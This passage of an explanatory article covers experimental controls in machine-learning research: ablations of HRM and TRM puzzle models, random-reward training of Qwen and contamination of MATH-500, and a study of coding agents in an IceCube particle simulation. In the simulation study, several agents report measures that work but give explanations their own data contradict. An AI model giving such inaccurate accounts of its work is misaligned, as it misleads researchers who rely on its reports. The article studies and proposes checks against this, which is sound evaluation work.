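The same Sudoku experiments show that the losses from separate ablations don't measure each part's share of the improvement, because how much a part contributes depends on which other parts are present. Jolicoeur-Martineau undid TRM's changes to HRM one at a time. Going back to HRM's training shortcut, which adjusts the network based on only the last two updates of each pass, lowered the score by 30.9 points. Going back to two separate networks lowered it by 5.0. The losses from all seven such changes add up to 79 points, but TRM scores only 32.4 points higher than HRM, which has roughly all seven of the older features at once.

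This also limits what we can conclude from ARC Prize's result about repeated computation within a pass. HRM gained little from it, but the ablation tested only one version of the idea. TRM gained a great deal from it once training accounted for every update in a full inner cycle.

#### Damage that has nothing to do with the mechanism

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, ran ablations on a trained copy of TRM, which uses puzzle IDs as HRM does. When they replaced the IDs with a blank label or random IDs, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They hypothesize that each ID works like a key to a stored program for that task. The drop to zero isn't strong evidence for this hypothesis. The ID tells the network which rule to apply, so we would expect a network trained this way to fail without it, however it solves the puzzles.

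Their test of voting is easier to interpret. TRM scored 29.25% with a single answer to the original grid and 40.00% with a majority vote over 1,000 altered copies, so the voting procedure, which needs neither a hierarchy nor a loop, added 10.75 points for this copy of the model.

One way to detect general damage is to compare an ablation with a random one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many separate features, to study HRM on Sudoku. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.63 points, while switching off 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. The random features served as a placebo control, which keeps the form of an intervention but removes its content. Without this control, the first result could have been mistaken for evidence that the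 50 most active features mattered more than others.

Rodrigues and Kang also got different results depending on how they replaced the fast module's state. On mazes, setting the state to zero at any single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, which alone would suggest that the state is almost irrelevant. Inserting the state from a different maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points. Perhaps the network can rebuild a blank state from the maze and the slow module, whereas a state that describes the wrong maze leads to errors.

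#### Removing a part before or after training

Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM reached 94% of its final accuracy after its first recursion step. Repetition may still matter more than this result suggests, because this copy of TRM had trained with it, and ARC Prize's experiments on HRM suggest that much of the benefit comes during training. Removing a part from a finished network tests whether that network still relies on it, so to find out whether the part helped produce a good network, researchers have to train another one without it. *LoopVL* (2026), which applies the slow-and-fast design to a model for images and text, trains a separate model from scratch for each schedule of slow and fast updates and, in a separate experiment, changes the schedule of a finished model.

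### Does the hierarchy still have a role?

Later studies indicate that HRM's hierarchy contributes little to solving puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with other networks of about the same size on 500 hard Sudoku puzzles. A flat transformer with an outer loop solved 51.4% of them, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer with one pass never solved more than 0.4%. The 51.4% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of four saved versions of the flat model, chosen by their scores on the same 500 puzzles. The other three solved between 25% and 35%, so the result is weak evidence that a flat model is better than HRM. But the gap between the looped and single-pass transformers is far too large to be explained by choosing the best version. Ge and colleagues had already found that a flat version could perform about as well as HRM on Sudoku.

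HRM's modules hold different information, but their roles change with the puzzle. On Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang found the developing solution mainly in the slow module's state. On mazes, the fast module's state carried the developing path, and the slow module mattered most at the final step. A fixed division between a planner and a worker doesn't obviously explain this change. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the hierarchy isn't what makes HRM strong, though it makes the model easier to study because researchers can alter the two states separately.

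The claim that the hierarchy stops HRM from settling too early also has problems. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can settle into several stable states, some of which correspond to wrong solutions, and that it tends to stay in the first one it reaches. The slow updates may keep the fast module active within a pass, but they don't reliably get HRM out of a wrong answer.

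HRM's inventors told ARC Prize that puzzle IDs had worked much better than showing the model the demonstration pairs directly when data were as scarce as in ARC, though ARC Prize didn't repeat that comparison. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the founders of the company behind HRM still believed it could surpass transformers entirely.

A later paper on language models, *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a reply on the hierarchy itself. It compares a billion-parameter HRM with other designs trained using about the same amount of computation. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2%, a looped transformer of the same size 76.2%, another recurrent design 79.9% and an ordinary transformer 75.3%. The looped transformer is close to the control that ARC Prize's study lacked, because it repeats its computation as much as HRM does but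 has no slow and fast modules.

This is the best evidence so far that the two-module design can help. It comes from HRM's inventors, who report its scores from a single trained model, so an independent repeat with several seeds would be useful. *HRM-Text* also compares HRM with a TRM-style model that uses one network for both the slow and the fast updates. At 0.6 billion parameters and with the same schedule of updates, the TRM-style model scored about as well as HRM or slightly better on most tests, but needed about twice the computation. So for language, the main benefit of two separate modules may be that they need less computation. The experiments don't include ARC-AGI, where the outer loop remains the better explanation for most of HRM's advantage over a single-pass transformer.

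## Training on random rewards: a placebo control

ARC Prize tested HRM's hierarchy by replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer. Ingredients that matter for the information they supply, such as the rewards a model receives for its answers during training, need a different kind of control. A researcher can test whether the content of the rewards matters by assigning them at random, as a placebo control. In 2025, researchers tried this on a standard method for teaching mathematics to language models. For one popular model, random rewards worked nearly as well as correct ones.

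Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from a base model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. The model answers a mathematics problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Benchmark scores often rise sharply, and the natural explanation is that the model learns from being rewarded for correct answers.

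A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and compares the rewards within that group. An answer with reward r gets the value

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

GRPO makes answers with a positive value more likely and answers with a negative value less likely. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a value of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

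### Five kinds of reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems that were not among their training problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. The table gives its gains after 300 training steps with each reward.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain (points) |
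|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches the most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it has something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The random reward is the cleanest placebo because it used the same problems and algorithm as the correct reward but carried no information about which answers were right. It produced almost three-quarters of the correct reward's gain. The incorrect reward is a weaker control because it used only some of the training problems, and its wrong answers may often have been close to the right ones.

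Shao and colleagues point out that the coin flip can't have raised Qwen's score just because most of its answers were already right. In that case, the coin flip would have mostly rewarded right answers, but it would have mostly penalised right answers too. They also changed the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% and 0.1%, and the score still rose by 15 to 20 points. With a chance of zero, every answer got the same reward, so there were no differences in reward for GRPO to use, and the model didn't change.

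Shao and colleagues then trained eight other models. In the Llama and OLMo models, which come from different developers than Qwen, random, incorrect and format rewards nearly always left scores flat or lowered them. Both OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. So the content of the rewards mattered for those models, and a researcher who had tested only Qwen would have missed this.

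Even for Qwen, we can't conclude that three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards had nothing to do with correctness. Training on random rewards and training on correct rewards can reach similar scores in different ways, and the model's answers suggest that they did.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues proposed that training amplified habits the base model already had, and studied one closely. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself, often accurately. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but 28.0% fits the overall score.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better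 at solving problems in words.

A rough calculation suggests that the increase in code use explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each kept the same accuracy while code use rose from 65% to 95.6%, the overall score would have risen by about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4-point gain. Even that estimate assumes that using code caused the higher accuracy, but the model may just have used code on easier problems.

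Shao and colleagues tested whether code was a cause by changing how often the model used it. They made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", and Qwen's accuracy rose by 15.0 points without training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. They also trained Qwen with a reward for any answer that contained the word "python", and its accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the prompt.

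Then they tried the reverse and withheld the reward from any answer that contained code. The format reward stopped helping, as they had expected. But the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Code therefore seems to be a cause of higher scores in this model, but not the only one. This test can't be run exactly on the random reward, because a reward that depends on whether an answer contains code is no longer random.

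#### Why would random rewards amplify anything?

On average, random rewards push each answer up as much as down. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the bias open in the first version of their paper, but in the 2026 revision they offer clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, as the explanation. Typically, once a token (a word or part of a word) has become 20% more likely in one round, clipping stops GRPO from pushing it further. A token with a probability of 5% reaches that limit at 6%, but a token with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because its limit would be 108%. Clipping therefore restrains rare choices more than habitual ones. With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

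Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. That calculation is not decisive because it ignores direction, and large random contributions can cancel out over many steps while a small, consistent bias adds up. The conflicting experiments are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. Chen and colleagues used almost the same settings as Shao and colleagues, but a different prompt.

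Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model, where damage means the push towards correct answers that random rewards fail to supply. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the expected damage equals the whole push that correct rewards would have supplied, so on average random rewards give correct answers no push at all. The formula may explain why training on random rewards does strong models little harm, but not why it improves them.

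### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed a simpler explanation. MATH-500 had been on the internet for years, and they suspected that Qwen had learned the problems from web pages, which researchers call contamination. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen, neither model reproduced any of the problems.

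On this account, Qwen had memorised the answers but often failed to produce them, and training with almost any reward made it better at retrieving them. Contamination can therefore raise the score both before and after training and still inflate the gain, because the trained model retrieves more of what it memorised.

MATH-500 was held out for the new training step, which used problems from elsewhere, but not for the base model, Qwen. Chen and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination, because they trained it on problems very similar to those in the test. A research agent that starts from a downloaded model has the same difficulty, since even a sequestered test doesn't help if the base model was trained on the test problems before the agent started work.

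The starting score of 49.4% may also be too low. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen is very sensitive to its prompt, and the follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen did much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a question. They concluded that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the template. This is a rival explanation to memorisation, because a model could get used to a template without memorising any problems.

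### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ most in what they predict for other models and for new problems. The table gives their predictions for random rewards.

| Explanation of Qwen's gain | Another model family | Problems the model can't have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified habit | Gain if the model has a useful habit | Gain if the habit helps there |
| Memorised test | Gain if the model has seen the test | No gain |
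| Getting used to the prompt | Gain if the prompt suits the model badly at first | Gain, for the same reason |
| Strong models tolerate noise | Gain if the model already solves most training problems | Gain if the problems aren't too hard |

Qwen improved when trained on random rewards, so learning from correctness is not the only way to improve.

The lack of gains in Llama and OLMo doesn't show whether habit or memory explains Qwen's gains, because those models had neither Qwen's effective use of code nor its memory of the test. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose sibling of the mathematics model, is more informative. Given part of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 21.2% of them, so it had some memory of the test. But its coding habit was a bad one, since it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Shao and colleagues report clear gains for this model from every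 reward except the random one. That fits the habit explanation somewhat better than the memory explanation, because amplifying a bad habit shouldn't help.

Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training later collapsed. They took this as evidence against contamination as the explanation, but they also say that both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed contamination on MATH-500. Their results from a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model are more useful. It didn't make similar gains, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce them.

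Results on newer problems further support the memory explanation. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which came after the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen, given the first 60% of each problem's text, could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. But a 10.2-point gain on 30 questions is only about three questions, so the comparison between the two editions is weak evidence by itself.

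Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as chains of fractions and squares. Qwen improved steadily when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which shrank on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explained the MATH-500 result.

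Two features of this experiment weaken the conclusion. First, the correct reward was a number between 0 and 1 that depended on how close the answer was, while the random reward was either 0 or 1, so the placebo differed from the real reward in form as well as content. Second, calculating a long expression is a different task from solving a competition problem, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Changing only the numbers in the old problems would be a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen kept its accuracy when the numbers changed, which counts against the idea that it had simply memorized the answers, but they didn't measure the effect of random rewards on those altered problems.

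### Evidence from 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. They could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by scaling certain neurons in its middle layers up or down.

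This is good evidence that retrieval happens, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from retrieval. Yan and colleagues treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, so their sample may include problems that Qwen solved for other reasons. They also report some of the largest gains on MinervaMath, another benchmark, although Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen could complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. A model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question, but memory doesn't easily explain gains this large on MinervaMath.

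Other model families have also produced mixed results. *Olmo 3* (2025) used random rewards to check its new models for contamination and found no gain. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in some unfinished versions of OLMo 2, saved partway through its training. One version started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, mostly because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

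Contamination in the strict sense can't explain these gains, because the problems were new. Familiarity with that type of problem might still explain them, since this stage of OLMo 2's training included task-focused data.

Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that strong models benefit because more of their answers are right. They recorded one set of answers with random rewards and trained an earlier and a later version of OLMo 2 on it. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a second set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. In each case, both versions learned from the same answers and rewards, so the number of right answers can't explain the difference, and something about the model itself must also matter.

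In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no measurement in 32 runs exceeded 23%. Picking the best run exaggerates the first result, but the second condition had as many runs, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model apparently improved at mathematics problems without seeing any during this training. Perhaps it learned to follow the instruction more reliably, including the required format for the final answer. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be superficial in this way.

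The training prompts also matter in other experiments. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a simplified test environment, random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's outputs more random and drastically reduced its abilities. An October review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Memory, code and the prompt probably all contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. The OLMo 2 results make it unlikely that contamination explains every gain from random rewards.

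### What a placebo should keep

Comparing a model before and after training, as is usual, can't test the value of correct rewards, because the trained model has also practiced with the prompt and had its parameters adjusted thousands of times. Removing the rewards doesn't solve this. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a reward to zero, the model didn't change, which by itself might suggest that the gain depends on rewarding correct answers. Assigning rewards by coin flip shows that GRPO needs rewards that differ between answers, and that for Qwen these needn't be related to correctness.

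A placebo should also match the real ingredient in form. In the arithmetic experiment, Wu and colleagues could have shuffled the graded rewards among the answers to each problem, which would have kept the reward values but removed their connection to the answers that earned them. If the shuffled rewards also failed, a difference in form could not explain the failure.

The same control can also support the natural explanation. Mao and colleagues took OLMo 2 from the end of its first stage of training and found that correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. For that model and those problems, nearly all of the improvement required correct rewards. Because results vary so much between models, the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new reward methods on several model families and routinely including random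 or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control.

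## Agents in a particle-detector simulation: testing under changed conditions

Random rewards helped with some models and problems much more than with others, and researchers can also vary conditions on purpose to test an explanation. An explanation of why a method works usually implies what should happen under conditions the agent hasn't tried, so trying them can show that the explanation is wrong. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) applied this idea to coding agents that had to find a way to tell two kinds of particle apart. Several agents found a measure that worked at some distances from the detector but explained it in a way that their own data contradicted.

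### Telling muons from electrons

IceCube is an observatory at the South Pole that detects neutrinos with light sensors 1.5 to 2.5 km deep in the ice. When a neutrino collides with an atom there, the collision can produce a muon or an electron. Either particle travels through the ice faster than light does, so it gives off a flash of Cherenkov light, which the Indian magazine Frontline compares to a sonic boom.

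At the study's energy of 40 GeV, a muon travels 100 to 200 m through the ice and emits light in a cone around its path. A nearby sensor receives a sharp burst of direct light, followed by a few late photons. An electron instead sets off a shower of secondary particles within a few metres. Their light travels in many directions and reaches the sensor more spread out in time. *IceCube event reconstruction* (Yuan, 2024) likewise explains to students that the first photons from a muon's track lie on the Cherenkov cone, while the light from a shower is diffuse and has a spherical front.

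This suggests a simple measure, the early fraction. For each event, meaning each simulated particle, it is

early fraction = (photons that arrive within W nanoseconds of the first) / (all photons in the event)

The early fraction is the share of a particle's photons that arrive within a short time window. If 5 of a muon's 14 photons do, its early fraction is 0.36. A window of about 1 nanosecond (ns) works well, and muons should have higher values than electrons. Human physicists devised this measure. In *WaνePID*, Eulig (2025) simulated particles at 80 GeV with a 3 ns window and found that muons had a higher early fraction than electrons at every distance studied. A classifier based on early light and distance raised the estimated purity of a sample of shower-like events by about 5 percentage points while keeping 20% of them. The later study's author therefore already knew a good answer when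 the agents started work.

The agents could run Geant4, a standard program for simulating how particles pass through matter, with a single light sensor in ice. Each agent could make at most six runs, each simulating 50 muons or 50 electrons 10 to 25 m from the sensor, and received the arrival time of every photon. A real sensor records only about ten pulses per event, so the agents were prompted for a measure that would still be reliable with so few pulses.

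### Four prompts and three models

Eulig ran 20 main episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five with each of four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro then attempted each prompt once, adding eight episodes.

The open-ended prompt gave the agents only the simulator and the question. The review prompt added five required steps, including writing a section titled "What could be wrong". The formula prompt gave them the early fraction and the physics behind it, and asked them to look for its limits. The misleading prompt suggested that a muon's light would arrive over a wider range of times, which is often true, and that more of an electron's light would come early, which is false.

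Eulig calls an episode "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" when the agent's result holds up when recomputed, but its explanation contradicts the agent's own data or fails at distances where the agent claims it holds.

| Prompt | Claude agents that chose the early fraction | Claude: right-looking result, wrong mechanism | Gemini: right-looking result, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
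| Review | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The conference abstract of *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* counts four of the eight Gemini episodes. The full paper counts three and classes the fourth as a plain failure, because its result didn't hold up either. That agent claimed almost complete separation at 10 m, but its measure ranked a muon and an electron correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

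None of the open-ended agents, Claude or Gemini, chose the early fraction. But all five Claude agents that were given its formula computed it correctly and noticed that it becomes unreliable at 25 m, where only about four photons per event reach the sensor.

Of the five Claude agents given the review prompt, four gave up on timing. Three switched to counting photons and one to a statistical combination of several measures. None of the four offered a mechanism, so the Claude column is weak evidence that the prompt prevents wrong explanations. In both runs with Gemini models, agents given the same prompt proposed a wrong mechanism, though they also ran in different software, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

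The count of four also leaves out some physics errors. Six of the 20 Claude agents described an electron's shower as a burst lasting a few nanoseconds, although in their own data the light spread over about 10 nanoseconds at larger distances. Eulig counted this error only when the agent used the description to defend its final measure.

### A window that tracked photon counts

Three of the five open-ended Claude agents made the same mistake. Alongside measures such as the number of photons, each computed the early fraction with a relative window, counting the photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of the event's own time range (from its first photon to its last) rather than in the first nanosecond. The table gives the average results for these agents' events, including the 1 ns window that none of them tried.

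| Window | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative (first 20–25% of the range) | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Relative (first 20–25% of the range) | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Absolute (first 1 ns) | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Absolute (first 1 ns) | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

At 10 m, the relative window separated the particles well. The agents thought this was because the electron's compact shower gave its light a sharper leading edge. If so, electrons should also have a larger share of their light in the first nanosecond than muons, but in the same events their share was less than half that of muons.

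According to Eulig, the relative window in fact reflected the number of photons. At 10 m, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. When there are more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late. A single late photon stretches the time range enough that the first quarter of it includes most of the light.

A rough calculation shows that photon counts alone can produce a gap. Suppose light from both particles had the same timing, with delays after the first photon following an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 ns. With 114 photons, the last would arrive on average about 53 ns after the first, and the first quarter of that range, about 13 ns, would include a little over 70% of the photons. With 14 photons, the last would arrive after about 32 ns, and the first quarter would include about 56%. The actual gap was wider, but the actual photons don't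 follow such a simple distribution. At 25 m, both particles left about four photons per event, and the gap disappeared.

A held-out test at 10 m would not have revealed the mistake. New simulated events at that distance would have the same imbalance in photon counts, so the relative window would separate the particles again, whichever explanation was right. Eulig accepts that such validation is enough when people will use a measure only under the conditions in which they tested it. For example, someone whose detector only records particles at 10 m could use the relative window without knowing why it works. But the agents were asked for physics that would hold more widely.

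The tie at 25 m is weaker evidence against the agents than the 1 ns result, because scattering in the ice could blur a sharp edge over longer distances. The agents had limited their claims to account for the fading gap, but their explanation of why the measure worked was still wrong. Eulig also applied the relative window to a larger sample of about 500 events per particle from other episodes. In that sample, the order reversed at 25 m, with muons at 0.53 and electrons at 0.48, which is harder to explain by blurring.

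Another way to separate the two explanations would be to delete photons at random from each electron event at 10 m until it had only as many as a typical muon event. If photon counts cause the gap, it should shrink a lot, and if electrons have a sharper leading edge, much of it should remain. This matched control would need no new simulation.

### Rejecting a falsehood and then getting the physics wrong

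All five Claude agents given the misleading prompt computed the early fraction and rejected the false claim that more of an electron's light comes early. One of them, in episode 19, then chose the width of an event, which is the standard deviation of its photon arrival times, as the best measure instead. The agent wrote that the length of a muon's track and the angle of its light spread the photons out over 10 to 15 ns.

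Its own results didn't support this. At 10 m the width was 6.73 ns for muons, well below the claimed range, and 6.52 ns for electrons, so the measure hardly separated them. The agent also dismissed the early fraction because it thought the particles changed order with distance. In its own table, muons were ahead at all three distances:

| Distance | Muons, early fraction (1 ns) | Electrons, early fraction (1 ns) |
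|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The width did separate the particles at 20 and 25 m, which is why the result looked right. To find where the width came from, Eulig removed the latest 5% of the photons in each event. The average width for muons fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns at 10 m and from 11.4 to 5.0 ns at 25 m. If the length of the track had spread out the bulk of the light, removing so few photons should not have made such a difference. Most of the width came from a few late photons, which had scattered in the ice or came from electrons that the muon had knocked loose along its path. Removing the same photons barely changed the early fraction.

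The agent rejected the planted false claim, so an evaluator who checked only that would have given it full marks. Rejecting the claim took one comparison in a table the prompt had asked for. The agent could have checked its own explanation with a similar comparison, but nobody asked it to.

### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a short test for explanations like these, called the regime-shift check. A regime is a range of conditions under which a result was obtained, such as a range of distances. In a simple example, the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with the review prompt claimed that electron events are wider than muon events at every distance tested.

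1. **Extract the mechanism.** Find the physical explanation in the agent's report. In this case, the agent believed that an electron's shower spreads its light over a longer time than a muon's track does.
2. **Derive a signed prediction.** Work out which way a comparison should go in a neighbouring regime that the agent didn't use to justify its claim. At 10 m, the agent had measured a width of 5.68 ns for electrons and 4.73 ns for muons. If the explanation is right, electrons should also be wider at 20 m.
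3. **Get the data.** Use existing results if there are any, and otherwise run one more simulation. This agent already had results for 20 m, where the width was 9.10 ns for electrons and 10.25 ns for muons.
4. **Score it.** The prediction has the wrong sign, so a person should review the explanation before anyone accepts a claim based on it.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with the same prompt claimed the opposite, that the geometry of Cherenkov light makes muon events wider. Its data supported this at 20 and 25 m but not at 10 m, where the threshold it proposed for picking out muons would have favoured electrons. Both agents' own results included numbers that contradicted their claims.

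The check flags four of the seven cases, episode 19 and all three Gemini episodes. For the three relative-window cases, Eulig uses a companion check that recomputes an established measure on the same data. This check, using a 1 ns window, revealed the problem with the claim about a sharper leading edge. But it requires someone to know a sound measure already, so it suits replications better than new discoveries.

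#### How far to trust it

Both checks flag all seven cases, but Eulig devised them after coding the episodes, so this is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. The evidence comes from one simulation, and Eulig coded every episode alone, having also worked on the human-made measure. Others can recompute the numbers from the released data, but deciding what an agent's explanation implies takes some judgement. Five episodes per prompt are enough to show that the failure occurs, but too few to estimate how often.

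Passing the check doesn't prove that an explanation is right. A wrong explanation may predict the correct sign at every distance someone tries. Even a guess has a good chance of being correct, because there are only two possible directions. The four steps also don't require a rival explanation that predicts the opposite sign.

The check can also flag a correct claim. With the misleading prompt, the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent claimed that muon events are wider. This held at 10 and 20 m, but at 25 m the widths in its data were 8.04 ns for muons and 8.89 ns for electrons. When Eulig pooled the runs at 25 m from all the episodes, muons were wider. The order was reversed in 5 of 26 runs, so an agent that correctly predicted the direction would fail the check about one time in five. The agent's physics may still be wrong, given what Eulig found about late photons, but this reversal is poor evidence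 of that. Repeating the simulation a few times and comparing the difference in width with the variation between runs would make the check more reliable.

### Who should derive the prediction?

Eulig hopes agents will learn to apply the check to themselves before they report a result. They may struggle most with the second step. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. The agents could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects. They then had to name the fault and propose a way to restore the organism to health.

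Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55% of them. A treatment can work without correcting the fault, because changing a different gene can compensate for it. The agents had been told to find the cause and had to commit to a diagnosis before proposing a treatment.

Gogleva and colleagues call an experiment discriminating if its outcome depends on which fault is present. They knew the true wiring of every organism, so they could check which experiments would have distinguished the true fault from a plausible alternative. In 91% of the sessions where such experiments existed, the agent ran at least one before giving its diagnosis. Yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct.

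To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models complete logs of earlier investigations. When the log included the predicted result of every experiment under each of two candidate faults, the models chose the right fault 88 to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, the rate fell to between 51 and 74%. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and compare it with a prediction, which is most of what the third and fourth steps require. They were much worse at producing the prediction.

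The models also read too much into noise. When the results expected from two faults differed by less than the measurement error, the correct answer was that the experiment couldn't distinguish them. The models gave that answer only 30 to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually picked the fault whose predicted result was numerically closer. An agent with this habit would probably worsen the regime-shift check's problem with noisy data.

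An evaluator can give the second step to someone else. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 tasks that resembles the check on a larger scale. An agent studies data and writes a hypothesis about what produced them. A separate language model then reads only the hypothesis and predicts whether some quantity would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. A program compares these predictions with the correct answers, which the agent never saw.

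The separate reader has no access to the data, so the agent gets no credit for patterns it noticed but left out of its explanation. Xie and colleagues also score empty hypotheses and, as a placebo control, hypotheses shuffled between tasks. The reader could still misunderstand a hypothesis, so the reader also gets a description of the true mechanism for comparison. Xie and colleagues report a substantial gap between the agents' hypotheses and the true mechanisms.

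### New data that can't separate the explanations

A held-out test can involve new conditions and still fail to distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one, the drag on a moving object was proportional to its speed to the power 1.6, rather than to its speed as in the textbook case. Chauhan tested each law the agent proposed on a later stretch of the same motion and on a new motion with different starting conditions.

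The agent's law predicted well enough to pass in all five drag worlds, but the agent found the altered law in only one. In one of the other four, the agent's analysis had suggested a power of about 1.54, close to the truth, but the agent chose the textbook law because it was simpler. The textbook law still passed, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10.

Suppose, for example, that two drag laws agree at a speed of 1, but one is proportional to speed and the other to speed to the power 1.6. Between speeds of 0.8 and 1.2, they differ by at most about 14%. At a speed of 4, the second gives 2.3 times as much drag as the first. A test at high speed would therefore be a discriminating held-out test, meaning one that uses new data from conditions where the rival explanations disagree. A hundred new motions at speeds near 1 would add much less.

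With altered gravity, by contrast, the agent found the right law in four of five worlds, but its predictions passed in only one. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the law's coefficients built up over several orbits. A prediction can therefore fail because of an inaccurate calculation even when the underlying idea is right. This is another reason for the regime-shift check to send a failure to a person rather than reject it outright. The study is small and unfinished, with 22 of 60 planned trials graded.

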